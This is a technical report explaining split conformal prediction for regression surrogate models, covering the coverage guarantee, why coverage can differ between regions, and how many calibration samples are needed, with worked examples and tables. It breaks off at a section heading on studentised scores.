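# Using conformal prediction to judge where a trained regression model is reliable, and how many calibration samples it needs

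## What does conformal prediction do with a trained regression model?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an interval around each of a model's predictions, with a stated probability that the interval contains the true value. It works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. It needs labelled samples that were not used to train the model, to measure how far off the predictions are. This report covers regression models, which output a number such as a price or a pressure, and the aim is to find out for which inputs such a model is reliable. Labelled samples can be expensive, so the user also wants to know how few are enough.

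Many current applications concern surrogate models, which are fast models, often neural networks, that scientists and engineers train to imitate a slow simulation. In *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) explain that in particle physics a network can produce in microseconds a number that the proper calculation takes minutes or hours to produce. This speed is of little use if nobody knows when the network is wrong, and a low average error doesn't show that. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) work on the airflow around cars, where a model with a low average error may still fail near the wheels, at sharp edges or under the body. They want intervals to help them choose which cars to simulate again in full.

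*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a surrogate predicts that a product will last 1,000 hours under certain operating conditions. How useful that prediction is depends on whether it is accurate to within 1 hour or 500. Let x be the operating conditions, y the lifetime that the full simulation returns, and f(x) the surrogate's prediction. The residual is y − f(x). The simulation's output is treated as the true value, so if the simulation misjudges real products, the prediction intervals don't account for that error.

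### The procedure

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version. The user first picks a target level, 1−α, the share of true values that the intervals should contain. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1.

1. Fix the trained model f and collect n labelled samples that played no part in its training. These form the calibration set.
2. For each calibration sample compute a score, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the true value. The usual choice is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|.
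3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
5. For any new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The half-width of the interval is q, the distance from the prediction to either end. When the score is the absolute residual, q is the same for every input.

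Suppose the engineer with the lifetime surrogate runs 19 extra simulations and gets these absolute residuals, in hours and sorted (the numbers are invented): 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 23, 26, 30, 34, 39, 47 and 88. For a 90% target, (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so k = 18 and q is the eighteenth score, 47 hours. A prediction of 1,000 hours becomes an interval from 953 to 1,047. The interval would be the same if the largest residual were 8,800 hours instead of 88. At a 95% target, k is 19 and the half-width rises to 88 hours. At 99%, the formula gives k = 20, which is more than the number of scores available.

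When k exceeds n, the interval should be infinite. Both Dubey and colleagues and Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, define q as infinite in this case. Jia and colleagues instead cap k at the number of scores in their software. This keeps every interval finite, but where the cap takes effect, the guarantee below falls short of the target.

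The calibration samples must be fresh, and the formula needs its "+1". Because the model was fitted to its training data, its residuals there tend to be smaller than its residuals on new inputs. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from training residuals can contain far too few true values. The "+1" is needed to reach the target coverage. With ten calibration samples and a 90% target, nine tenths of the scores lie at or below the ninth smallest, but using that score as the cutoff covers a new value with probability 9/11, about 82%. The formula picks the tenth score, which gives 10/11, about 91%. The proof shows where these fractions come from.

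### Why the guarantee holds

The only assumption the proof makes about the data is that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Informally, for any collection of values, all orderings are equally likely (Shafer and Vovk, 2008, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite stock, even though they are not independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The assumption therefore holds if an engineer picks the calibration samples and test cases at random from 500 finished simulations. It may not hold if the engineer calibrates on last year's designs and predicts this year's, a problem that a later section discusses.

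Exchangeability also determines what counts as a sample. A simulated car may have thousands of surface points, but the errors at points on the same car tend to rise and fall together, so shuffling points between cars would change the joint distribution of the errors. The safe choice is to treat each whole simulation as one sample. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) does this when it calibrates trained models of physical systems, without retraining them, on about 100 complete simulated trajectories. Its guarantee applies to each component of the predicted field separately, so the whole field may not lie inside the intervals at once.

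Now the argument itself. Add the score of the new sample to the n calibration scores, which makes n+1 numbers. The model f is fixed and the samples are exchangeable, so the scores are exchangeable too. If no two of them are equal, the new score is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest: each rank has probability 1/(n+1). The interval contains the true value exactly when the new score is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score has rank k or less among all n+1 numbers, counting from the smallest. Its probability is therefore

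P(true value in the interval) = k/(n+1).

Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, it is at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1. Dividing by n+1 gives

1−α ≤ P(true value in the interval) < 1−α + 1/(n+1).

For the engineer's 19 samples, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%. With 20 samples, k would be 19 and the probability would be 19/21, or 90.5%. The lower bound still holds when scores are tied, but coverage can exceed the upper bound, so Angelopoulos and colleagues add a term to the upper bound for the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Ties are rarely a concern for continuous quantities such as lifetimes or pressures.

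The proof does not depend on how good f is. A poor surrogate gets the same coverage as a good one, but its larger residuals make its intervals wider. The proof also works for any score, not only the absolute residual, provided the user chooses both the score and the model before looking at the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which someone keeps whichever of two trained models has the smaller squared error on the calibration set, then computes q from that same set. The guarantee no longer holds, because this choice favours a model whose calibration scores happen to be small.

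### Where the method comes from

Statisticians had worked on related ideas, called tolerance regions, since the 1940s. Conformal prediction goes back to work by Alex Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders in 1999. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer collected the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* in 2005. The original form, now known as full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. For each new input, it retrains the model with each candidate value of y included in the data, and keeps the candidates whose residuals are not unusually large compared with the others. This retraining takes too much computation for most modern models.

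Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues proposed the split version in 2002, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. It trains the model once and calibrates on separate samples. They called the method inductive, a name some of the literature still uses. Their proof holds with the training set fixed, which suits a user who receives a finished model. They tested the method on the Boston Housing data, which lists house prices with 13 attributes each, using 100 random splits with 99 calibration samples each. At a 90% target, the intervals contained between 93.6% and 97.7% of the true prices, depending on the variant of the regression method. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this as confirmation, which it is for the lower bound on coverage. By the formula above, though, 99 samples without ties should give 90% on average, so the surplus must have another cause, which the paper does not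 name. They also tried the method on simulated bank queues, predicting the fraction of customers turned away, which ranged from 0 to 0.7. The 90% intervals had a median width of 0.29, so they may be valid but are too wide to be very helpful.

Lei and colleagues brought the method to a wider audience in statistics. They thought the split version had been overlooked, and argued for it in regression with many input variables, where competing methods needed strong assumptions. They credited the lower bound to Vovk and added the upper bound themselves. They write the upper bound for the split version as 1−α + 2/(n+2), because their n counts the training and calibration samples together, in equal numbers.

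### What the percentage averages over

The 90% in the guarantee is a probability over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new sample. It describes the procedure, not the particular interval it produces. Shafer and Vovk explain this limit in terms of betting. Before anyone has seen the data, a 95% method justifies offering odds of 19 to 1 that the interval will contain the true value. Once the data and the interval are known, the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it.

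It helps to keep three quantities apart. Write C(x) for the interval at input x.

- **Average coverage** is P(y in C(x)), with both the calibration set and the new sample random. The literature calls it marginal coverage, and it is what the rank argument bounds.
- **Realised coverage** is the same probability given the one calibration set actually drawn, averaged over new inputs.
- **Regional coverage** is the probability that C(x) contains y given that x falls in a particular region, such as high operating temperatures.

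If a thousand engineers with the same surrogate each drew 19 calibration samples and computed a threshold, 90% of the intervals across all of them and all their new inputs would contain the true value. But each engineer has only one threshold, and its realised coverage may be well below 90% if the surrogate happened to predict those 19 samples unusually well. How far realised coverage differs from 90% depends on n, and this is the main reason the size of the calibration set matters.

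Coverage in a region of the input space can differ from the average even with unlimited calibration data. Average coverage is the mean of the regional coverages, weighted by the share of inputs in each region. If 90% of inputs come from ordinary conditions with 95% coverage, and the other 10% come from extreme conditions with 45% coverage, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. This meets a 90% coverage guarantee, even though the intervals for extreme conditions miss the true value 55% of the time.

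### Two meanings of "reliable in a region"

A user who asks whether the model is reliable in some region may be asking whether its errors there are small enough for the purpose, or whether regional coverage of the intervals reaches the target. Answering the first question requires a tolerance τ, the largest error the user can accept. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues reserve "reliable" for uncertainty estimates that meet a statistical guarantee, and call narrow intervals "informative". Shafer and Vovk's corresponding terms are "validity" and "efficiency". Neither pair of terms takes account of τ, which depends on the application.

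The two tests can give different results. With a constant half-width q, both depend on r, the 90th percentile of the absolute residual in the region. The interval meets a 90% coverage target there if r is at most q. The predictions are accurate enough for 90% of inputs if r is at most the tolerance τ. The table applies both tests to the engineer's surrogate, which has a half-width of 47 hours, for four imaginary regions and two possible tolerances.

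| 90th percentile of error in the region | Interval honest (q = 47 h)? | Accurate enough if τ = 30 h? | Accurate enough if τ = 60 h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 h | yes | yes | yes |
| 40 h | yes | no | yes |
| 55 h | no | no | yes |
| 90 h | no | no | no |

In the second region, the intervals contain the true value as often as they should, but an engineer who needs accuracy within 30 hours still cannot use the predictions. An engineer who can accept errors of up to 60 hours can use the predictions in the third region, even though the intervals there contain too few of the true values. The fourth region is the dangerous one for this second engineer, because the reported half-width of 47 hours is within tolerance but more than a tenth of the errors exceed 60 hours.

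If the intervals in a region contain the true value at least 90% of the time and their half-width is no more than τ, then at least 90% of the predictions in that region are within τ of the true value, and the region passes both tests. The half-width is known for every new input without a label, but checking coverage within a region requires labels, and the rank argument guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs.

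## Does 90% coverage on average mean 90% coverage in every region?

It does not, as the previous section showed. To see how a single half-width causes the gap, suppose half of a model's inputs lie in region A, where its errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other half lie in region B, where the standard deviation is 3. Region A might be ordinary operating conditions and region B extreme ones. With enough calibration samples, split conformal prediction on absolute residuals settles on the half-width q at which the two regional coverages average 90%:

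½ P(|error in A| ≤ q) + ½ P(|error in B| ≤ q) = 0.9.

The solution is q ≈ 3.85. In A this is almost four standard deviations, so nearly every true value falls inside the interval. In B it is less than 1.3 standard deviations, and a fifth of the true values fall outside.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 3 |
| Coverage with the single half-width, 3.85 | 99.99% | 80% |
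| Half-width that would give 90% | 1.64 | 4.93 |
| Share of errors no larger than 2 | 95% | 50% |
| Share of errors no larger than 4 | 99.99% | 82% |

The intervals in A are more than twice as wide as they need to be, and those in B are about a fifth too narrow. Collecting more calibration samples only brings q closer to 3.85.

### A constant width cannot rank regions

Suppose the engineer trusts the model wherever the half-width is at most the tolerance τ. At τ = 2, the half-width of 3.85 is too large, so the engineer rejects both regions, although 95% of the errors in A are within the tolerance. At τ = 4, the engineer accepts both, although 18% of the errors in B exceed the tolerance.

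The same problem occurs at other tolerances. If at least 90% of predictions must be within τ, A qualifies from τ = 1.64 upwards and B from τ = 4.93, so we should accept A and reject B at any tolerance between those values. Using the single width, we would wrongly reject A if τ is below 3.85 and wrongly accept B if it is 3.85 or higher.

A half-width that is the same for every input cannot show in which regions the model is more reliable. The calibration residuals contain this information, since those from B are typically three times as large as those from A, but plain split conformal prediction discards it by pooling all the residuals before computing the threshold. Later sections cover methods that keep it, for example by dividing each residual by an estimate of the local spread or by computing a separate threshold for each region.

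### How low regional coverage can fall

Average coverage limits the miss rate in any one region, because every miss there also counts towards the overall miss rate. If a region holds a share δ of the inputs and the overall miss rate is at most α, the region's miss rate is at most α/δ. For a region with half the inputs and a 90% target, this limit is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Region B's miss rate is therefore close to the maximum for a region of its size.

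Rare conditions are the most exposed to low coverage. If a region holds a tenth of the inputs, every interval there could miss and average coverage could still be 90%. If B held only a tenth of the inputs in the example, most of the pooled residuals would be small ones from A, so the half-width would shrink to 1.93 and coverage in B would drop to 48%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose predicted ranges for a drug's effect on blood pressure are right 95% of the time on average, but never for patients under 25. By the limit above, patients under 25 can make up at most 5% of the total in this case.

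The same reasoning works for single inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that at least a fraction 1−δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1−α/δ, where coverage at an input is averaged over calibration sets. With a 90% target (α = 0.1), at least half of all inputs have at least 80% coverage, for any data distribution. But the bound reaches zero at δ = 0.1, so it guarantees no coverage for the tenth of inputs with the lowest coverage.

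Uneven coverage also occurs in real data. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages, with a target error rate of 5%, and tested it on 1,000 others. This is a classification task, so the method outputs a set of labels instead of an interval. Over eight runs, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs, and 2.9% for the rest.

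### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Ideally, a method would guarantee 90% coverage at each individual input. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk proved that no useful method, conformal or not, can do this when inputs vary continuously, as temperatures and speeds do. Suppose a method takes n independent labelled samples and, whatever distribution they come from, covers the true value with probability at least 1−α at almost every input (all except a set with total probability zero). Then, for any continuous distribution of inputs, its intervals are infinitely long with probability at least 1−α at almost every input.

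Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. They take any input x, such as a temperature of exactly 81.3 degrees, and any value y, even an implausible one such as a lifetime of ten million hours. They then imagine a second data source that yields the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise behaves like the real source.

1. The real source produces exactly 81.3 degrees with probability zero. Under the second source, then, whenever the input is x the true value is y. The method's guarantee holds for every distribution, so its interval at x must contain y with probability at least 1−α.
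2. The chance that n samples from the second source include the planted pair is at most nε. With 1,000 samples and ε equal to one in ten million, that is 0.01%. Without the planted pair, the samples look just like samples from the real source.
3. Under the real source, the interval at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1−α−nε. This holds for every ε above zero, however small, so the probability is at least 1−α.

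Since y could be any number, the interval at x must contain each number on the line with probability at least 90%, so its expected length is infinite. A method that ignores the data can meet this requirement by reporting the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%, and no method with the guarantee can give shorter intervals on average.

The intervals can be infinitely wide even on well-behaved data, because the proof applies however smooth the true distribution is. They are infinite because the method must also achieve the required coverage for every other distribution that n samples could not distinguish from the true one.

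Inputs that recur are an exception. For example, if x is one of five product types, many calibration samples have the same value of x, and the user can calibrate on those alone.

Barber and colleagues considered the weaker requirement of 1−α coverage in every region that holds at least a share δ of the inputs. By the α/δ limit, split conformal prediction meets this requirement if its overall target is raised to 1−αδ. In the two-region example, 90% coverage in every region with at least half the inputs requires a 95% target, which raises the half-width to 4.93. This gives B exactly 90% coverage but is three times the half-width A requires. Extending the guarantee to every region with at least a tenth of the inputs requires a 99% target and a half-width of 6.98.

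This solution is crude, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better for continuous inputs, because "every region" includes even scattered sets of inputs. Their proof replaces the continuous distribution with a finite list of samples, so long that n draws from it cannot be told apart from n draws from the original distribution. Each input on the list has only one true value, so a region can consist of exactly those inputs where the model's error is large.

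### What a method can still guarantee

A useful guarantee requires restricting either the regions or the data. The simplest option is to fix a limited set of regions before looking at the calibration scores. Lei and Wasserman call coverage within each cell of a fixed partition "local validity". It is achievable because a cell with positive probability, unlike a single point, receives repeated samples. Samples in the same cell are exchangeable, so the rank argument from the previous section applies within it.

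The regions may also overlap. Barber and colleagues discuss using every ball in the input space that contains at least a fraction δ of the inputs, so that each patient gets a guarantee over a group of similar patients. Their method computes a threshold for each region with enough calibration samples, then gives each input the largest threshold of any such region that contains it.

How well this works depends on how varied the collection of regions is. The VC dimension measures this variety. It is the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. Balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. The intervals are close to the best possible of their kind when the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)², up to an unspecified constant, where n is the number of calibration samples. With five input variables, the VC dimension of balls is 6, but δn/(log n)² is only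 about 2 for δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000. The coverage guarantee still holds for small calibration sets, but this theorem does not guarantee that the intervals will be reasonably narrow.

Another option is to replace regions with weighted neighbourhoods. The guarantee then applies to coverage averaged over inputs near a chosen point, with closer inputs given more weight. Localised conformal prediction, described in a later section, builds on this idea.

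The remaining option is to assume that the distribution of true values changes smoothly with the input, which rules out the planted pair in the proof. Under regularity conditions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into cells that shrink as the number of samples grows, and the coverage of their intervals approaches the target at every input. This limiting result gives little assurance to an engineer with 50 simulations. Smoothness is often plausible for a physical system, but it can fail where behaviour changes abruptly, and a small calibration set may contain no samples from that region.

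### When average coverage is enough

Coverage differs little between regions if the model's errors are about the same size everywhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that when the scores have similar distributions in different groups, plain split conformal prediction may already come close to the target coverage in each. In the two-region example, if the standard deviation in B were 1.2 instead of 3, the single half-width would be 1.82. Coverage would then be 93% in A and 87% in B, which many users could accept.

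When errors do not depend on the input, a constant width is right, and a more elaborate method can make coverage uneven. Lei and Wasserman illustrate this with an input and a true value that are independent standard normal variables. Intervals of ±1.64 give 90% coverage at every input. The smallest set in the plane that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc, and using its vertical slices as intervals also gives 90% coverage on average. But coverage is 97% at x = 0 and 56% at x = 2, and beyond x = 2.15 the interval is empty.

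It is harder to establish whether errors are this uniform in practice. Colombo compared plain split conformal prediction with three methods designed to adapt to the input, using four public datasets and a 95% target. On the airfoil noise dataset, the estimated variance of coverage across inputs was 0.013 for the plain method and between 0.012 and 0.015 for the adaptive methods. These differences are within the variation between random splits of the data.

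This result is only weak evidence for the plain method, because the measurement is so noisy. Colombo estimates coverage at each input from the hits and misses of its nearest neighbours, about five for a dataset of this size. Even if coverage were 95% everywhere, an average of five hits and misses would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.0095. At a 95% target, the two-region example has coverage of 100% in A and 90% in B, a variance of only 0.0025. Such a test could easily miss unevenness of that size.

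Average coverage is also enough for a user who cares only about the total number of misses. Someone who screens 10,000 designs, and loses the same amount from each miss wherever it occurs, can plan for about 1,000 misses at a 90% target. A single width is also simple and needs no choice of regions. However, average coverage doesn't show which predictions to replace with a full simulation, and it depends on future inputs having the same mix of regions as the calibration set. A search for better designs can easily change that mix. If the search drifts towards extreme conditions until 80% of the inputs come from region B, average coverage with the half-width of 3.85 falls to 84%.

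## How many calibration samples does split conformal prediction need?

The number depends on how strong a coverage guarantee the user needs. At a 90% target, nine samples are enough for finite intervals and average coverage of at least 90%. But that average is taken over many possible calibration sets, and the user has only one. With nine samples, one calibration set in twenty gives realised coverage below 72%. A user who wants to be 95% confident that realised coverage is at least 90% needs 29 samples or more, and has to accept wider intervals. Thousands of samples are needed for the ordinary threshold to reliably give realised coverage within one percentage point of 90%.

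### The minimum for a finite interval

The interval is finite only if k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is at most n. This is the case when (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ (1−α)/α.

The minimum is therefore 9 samples for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

With the minimum number of calibration samples, k equals n and the threshold is the largest score, so a single bad prediction sets the half-width for every input. The engineer's 19 residuals are the minimum for a 95% target.

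### How much realised coverage varies

For continuous scores, the distribution of realised coverage has an exact formula, and it takes only a few steps to derive.

1. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. The interval contains the true value when the new score is at most q, so realised coverage is C = F(q).
2. If S is a random score, F(S) is the share of all possible scores that are no larger than S. This share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, a score has a 30% chance of being among the lowest 30%.
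3. Applying F to the n calibration scores therefore gives n independent uniform numbers in the same order as the scores. Since q is the k-th smallest score, C is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers.
4. The k-th smallest is at most c exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most c. Each is at most c with probability c, so P(C ≤ c) is the probability of at least k successes in n trials with success probability c.

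Differentiating this binomial probability with respect to c gives a density proportional to c^(k−1) (1−c)^(n−k), which is the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), which matches the average coverage from the rank argument. Its variance is k(n+1−k)/((n+1)²(n+2)), or about α(1−α)/(n+2).

The result is older than conformal prediction. Vovk traces it to Samuel Wilks and John Tukey's work on tolerance regions in the 1940s. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the usual guarantee as concerning only the mean of this distribution, while the distribution's lower tail determines how often a user draws an unfavourable calibration set.

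The risk depends only on n and k, not on the model, the data or the choice of score, so an engineer can calculate it before running any simulations. The table shows the risk for a 90% target.

| Calibration samples n | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of realised coverage (points) | Chance that it is below 90% | One calibration set in 20 gives less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 9.0 | 39% | 72% |
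| 20 | 19th | 6.3 | 39% | 78% |
| 50 | 46th | 4.1 | 43% | 83% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 | 45% | 85% |
| 200 | 181st | 2.1 | 47% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 | 48% | 88% |

As the number of calibration samples grows, the chance that realised coverage falls below 90% rises towards one half, because the distribution of coverage becomes more symmetric around the target. The size of the shortfall shrinks, but slowly, since halving the standard deviation of coverage takes about four times as many samples.

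For the engineer's 19 residuals and half-width of 47 hours, realised coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. It has a 42% chance of being below 90% and an 8% chance of being below 80%. The engineer cannot tell from the 19 residuals whether coverage is below either level.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. They drew absolute errors from a normal distribution, calibrated 10,000 times at a 90% target, and computed the coverage of each calibrated predictor exactly from the known error distribution. With 100 samples, about 46% of the predictors had coverage below 90%, and about 10% had coverage below 86%. The formula gives 45% and 9%. They point out that users can learn little about this spread from the usual guarantee, which places average coverage between 90% and 91% in this case.

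*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration samples for most purposes, since realised coverage at a 90% target is then typically between 88% and 92%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives exact minimum sizes. For the same target, at least 128 samples are needed for realised coverage to fall within 5 percentage points of 90% with 95% probability, and at least 3,448 for it to fall within 1 point. These minimums also treat coverage that is too high as a failure, though a user worried only about values falling outside their intervals may not mind high coverage.

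A thousand labelled samples is a modest number for a company with a large database, but a lot for someone whose simulations take days, and in much of medicine. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size. The claim is true of coverage averaged over many calibration sets, but they argue that this average is only relevant to someone who keeps recalibrating on fresh data. A hospital would calibrate a model once, or rarely, and then use it on many patients. If that calibration set is unlucky, the intervals or sets of possible diagnoses for all those patients will have coverage that is too low.

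They demonstrated this with a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. With ten calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of calibrations had coverage below 85%. They also tried 50 and 200 images and report that the problem disappeared only at 200. These results agree with the Beta distribution, which gives a 20% chance of coverage below 85% for ten samples, 11% for 50 and 1.5% for 200. Although the model is a classifier, the criticism applies equally to regression.

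The Beta distribution needs a stronger assumption than the average guarantee, which needs only exchangeability. Suppose an engineer has 20 finished simulations and picks 19 at random for calibration. The remaining one is exchangeable with the others, so the 90% average holds. But if no other simulations exist, the 19 chosen determine which one is left, and its true value is either inside the interval or not, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws from a single distribution when they discuss realised coverage. Marques F. shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence is also enough, if realised coverage means the long-run share of true values that the intervals contain.

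### What a finite test set adds to the spread

Nobody can observe realised coverage directly. In practice, the user counts hits on a test set of m further labelled samples, and this count has its own random error. Given realised coverage C, the number of hits is binomial with success probability C. Since C itself varies from one calibration set to another, the measured coverage follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, as both Marques F. and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) show. At a 90% target its variance is roughly

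0.09/(n+2) + 0.09/m.

With 100 calibration samples and 100 test samples, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 from calibration alone. If the target is 90%, a measured coverage of 86% is within one standard deviation and gives no reason to suspect a mistake.

Vovk's spam filter experiment shows this scatter. It used 999 calibration messages, 1,000 test messages and a 5% error target, and its eight runs had error rates between 4.1% and 7.7%. With 0.05 × 0.95 in place of 0.09, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so seven of the runs are within two standard deviations of the target and the run at 7.7% is nearly three away. Vovk reports that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors.

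Jia and colleagues measured the effect of calibration size on a real surrogate model that predicts a car's drag coefficient. They had predictions for 400 cars, each from a model not trained on that car. For each of five calibration sizes, they randomly split the cars into calibration and evaluation sets 500 times. The table shows results for three of the five sizes, next to the standard deviation that the Beta distribution predicts from calibration alone.

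| Calibration cars | Mean coverage | Measured standard deviation of coverage (points) | Predicted from calibration alone (points) | Interval width, mean ± standard deviation (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 91.2% | 3.5 | 4.6 | 34.7 ± 4.8 |
| 120 | 90.2% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 32.3 ± 2.6 |
| 200 | 90.0% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 31.7 ± 1.9 |

The finite evaluation set accounts for much of the spread in the measured coverage column at the larger calibration sizes, which is why a fivefold increase in calibration data appears to barely help. With 200 cars for calibration, at most 200 remain for evaluation, and the beta-binomial formula then predicts a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which is what Jia and colleagues found.

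At 40 cars, the measured spread is smaller than calibration alone should produce, probably because of the choice of score. The model outputs a rough interval, which calibration can widen but never narrow. On the separate official test set, the uncalibrated intervals already contained 84% of the true values, so even a very unlucky calibration set could not push coverage far below that. Plain absolute residuals put no such lower limit on coverage, so the experiment understates how much a user of the plain method would gain from more calibration samples.

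The widths are more informative here because measuring them doesn't require counting hits. Their standard deviation falls from 14% of the mean width to 6%. With 40 cars, two engineers using the same surrogate could easily report half-widths that differ by a fifth, which matters if they compare the half-width with a tolerance.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* recommends repeating the random split at least 100 times and checking that the average coverage is close to the target. This is a good way to find errors in the code, but it cannot show whether the threshold the user adopts happens to give coverage above or below the target.

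### A threshold that reaches the target with 95% confidence

A user who cannot accept a 45% chance of falling short can choose a higher threshold. The highest available is the largest calibration score. Its realised coverage is below 90% only if all n scores fall within the lowest 90% of the score distribution, which has probability 0.9^n. For this probability to be at most 5%, n must be at least 29, since 0.9^28 is 5.2% and 0.9^29 is 4.7%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 59 samples for 95% coverage and 299 for 99% coverage.

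With fewer than 29 samples, no finite threshold gives 95% confidence in at least 90% coverage for every error distribution. The engineer with 19 residuals can still have 95% confidence that realised coverage is at least 85% by using the largest residual, 88 hours, as the half-width. For the ordinary half-width of 47 hours, that lower bound is 77%.

More samples allow a less extreme threshold. By step 4 of the derivation, the probability that the k-th smallest score gives realised coverage below 90% equals the probability of at least k successes in n trials, each with success probability 0.9. The user takes the smallest k for which this probability is at most 5%. With 46 samples, the user can skip the largest score and use the second largest. With 61, the user can skip the two largest scores, and with 76 the three largest. Skipping the largest scores matters when a few errors are enormous,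 because the half-width no longer depends on the worst one.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose this adjusted quantile for surrogate models with little calibration data. The user sets a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, and their software finds the lowest threshold that satisfies both. It can also calculate the coverage that an existing threshold achieves with a given confidence, or the number of samples needed to meet the user's requirements. The paper's equation for k contains an error. It sets the probability of coverage falling below the minimum to 1−α, but this should be α, because the paper defines 1−α as the confidence level.

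Vovk stated the underlying condition in 2012. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the same calculation for binary classifiers. This amounts to running split conformal prediction at a stricter target, and the difference between the stricter and original targets shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

This makes the intervals wider. The table shows by how much for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The last column assumes normally distributed errors and compares the half-width at the new average coverage with the half-width that gives exactly 90% coverage.

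| Calibration samples n | Ordinary threshold | Adjusted threshold | Average coverage after adjustment | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th score | 29th | 96.7% | 29% |
| 50 | 46th | 49th | 96.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 91st | 96th | 95.0% | 19% |
| 200 | 181st | 188th | 93.5% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 91.5% | 5% |

Real errors often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which makes the extra width larger. In the engineer's data, moving from the eighteenth score to the nineteenth increases the half-width from 47 to 88 hours. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues accept that the intervals may become too wide to be useful, and that the user can find this out only by looking at them. They suggest relaxing one of the two requirements. With 100 samples, reducing the minimum coverage from 90% to 85% lowers the adjusted threshold from the 96th score to the 92nd and, if the errors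 are normally distributed, cuts the extra width from 19% to about 3%.

This seems a sensible trade-off for many users. An engineer who reports coverage of "at least 85%, with 95% confidence" is using almost the same intervals as one who reports "90% on average", but the first statement applies to the specific threshold in use.

The exact binomial calculation is also a better choice than Vovk's simpler bound, which raises the coverage target by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted probability of falling short. For 90% coverage and δ = 5%, the bound needs at least 170 samples to give a finite interval, almost six times the true minimum. With 1,000 samples, it sets the target at 93.9%, when 91.5% is enough.

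By raising the threshold, a user can guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence from 29 calibration samples, which is useful if the wider intervals are still narrow enough for the purpose. With the ordinary threshold, ten samples guarantee only 74% coverage at the same confidence. Kladny and colleagues conclude that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large, but this describes the ordinary threshold and is too pessimistic as a general statement. They exempt some related methods from their criticism, including PAC confidence sets.

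Independent samples are enough to give split conformal prediction this protection, but not full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate value. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, one can construct a score for which full conformal prediction has zero realised coverage with probability close to α. At a 90% target, about one dataset in ten would then give intervals that always miss, even though average coverage still met the guarantee. The score is contrived, and ordinary scores may behave well, but no general guarantee rules out this failure.

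These counts are all for a single threshold. The confidence is about coverage averaged over all inputs, so coverage can still be low in a particular region. A user who wants the same confidence for each region separately needs at least 29 samples in each one.

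## How do studentised scores show which regions are hard?

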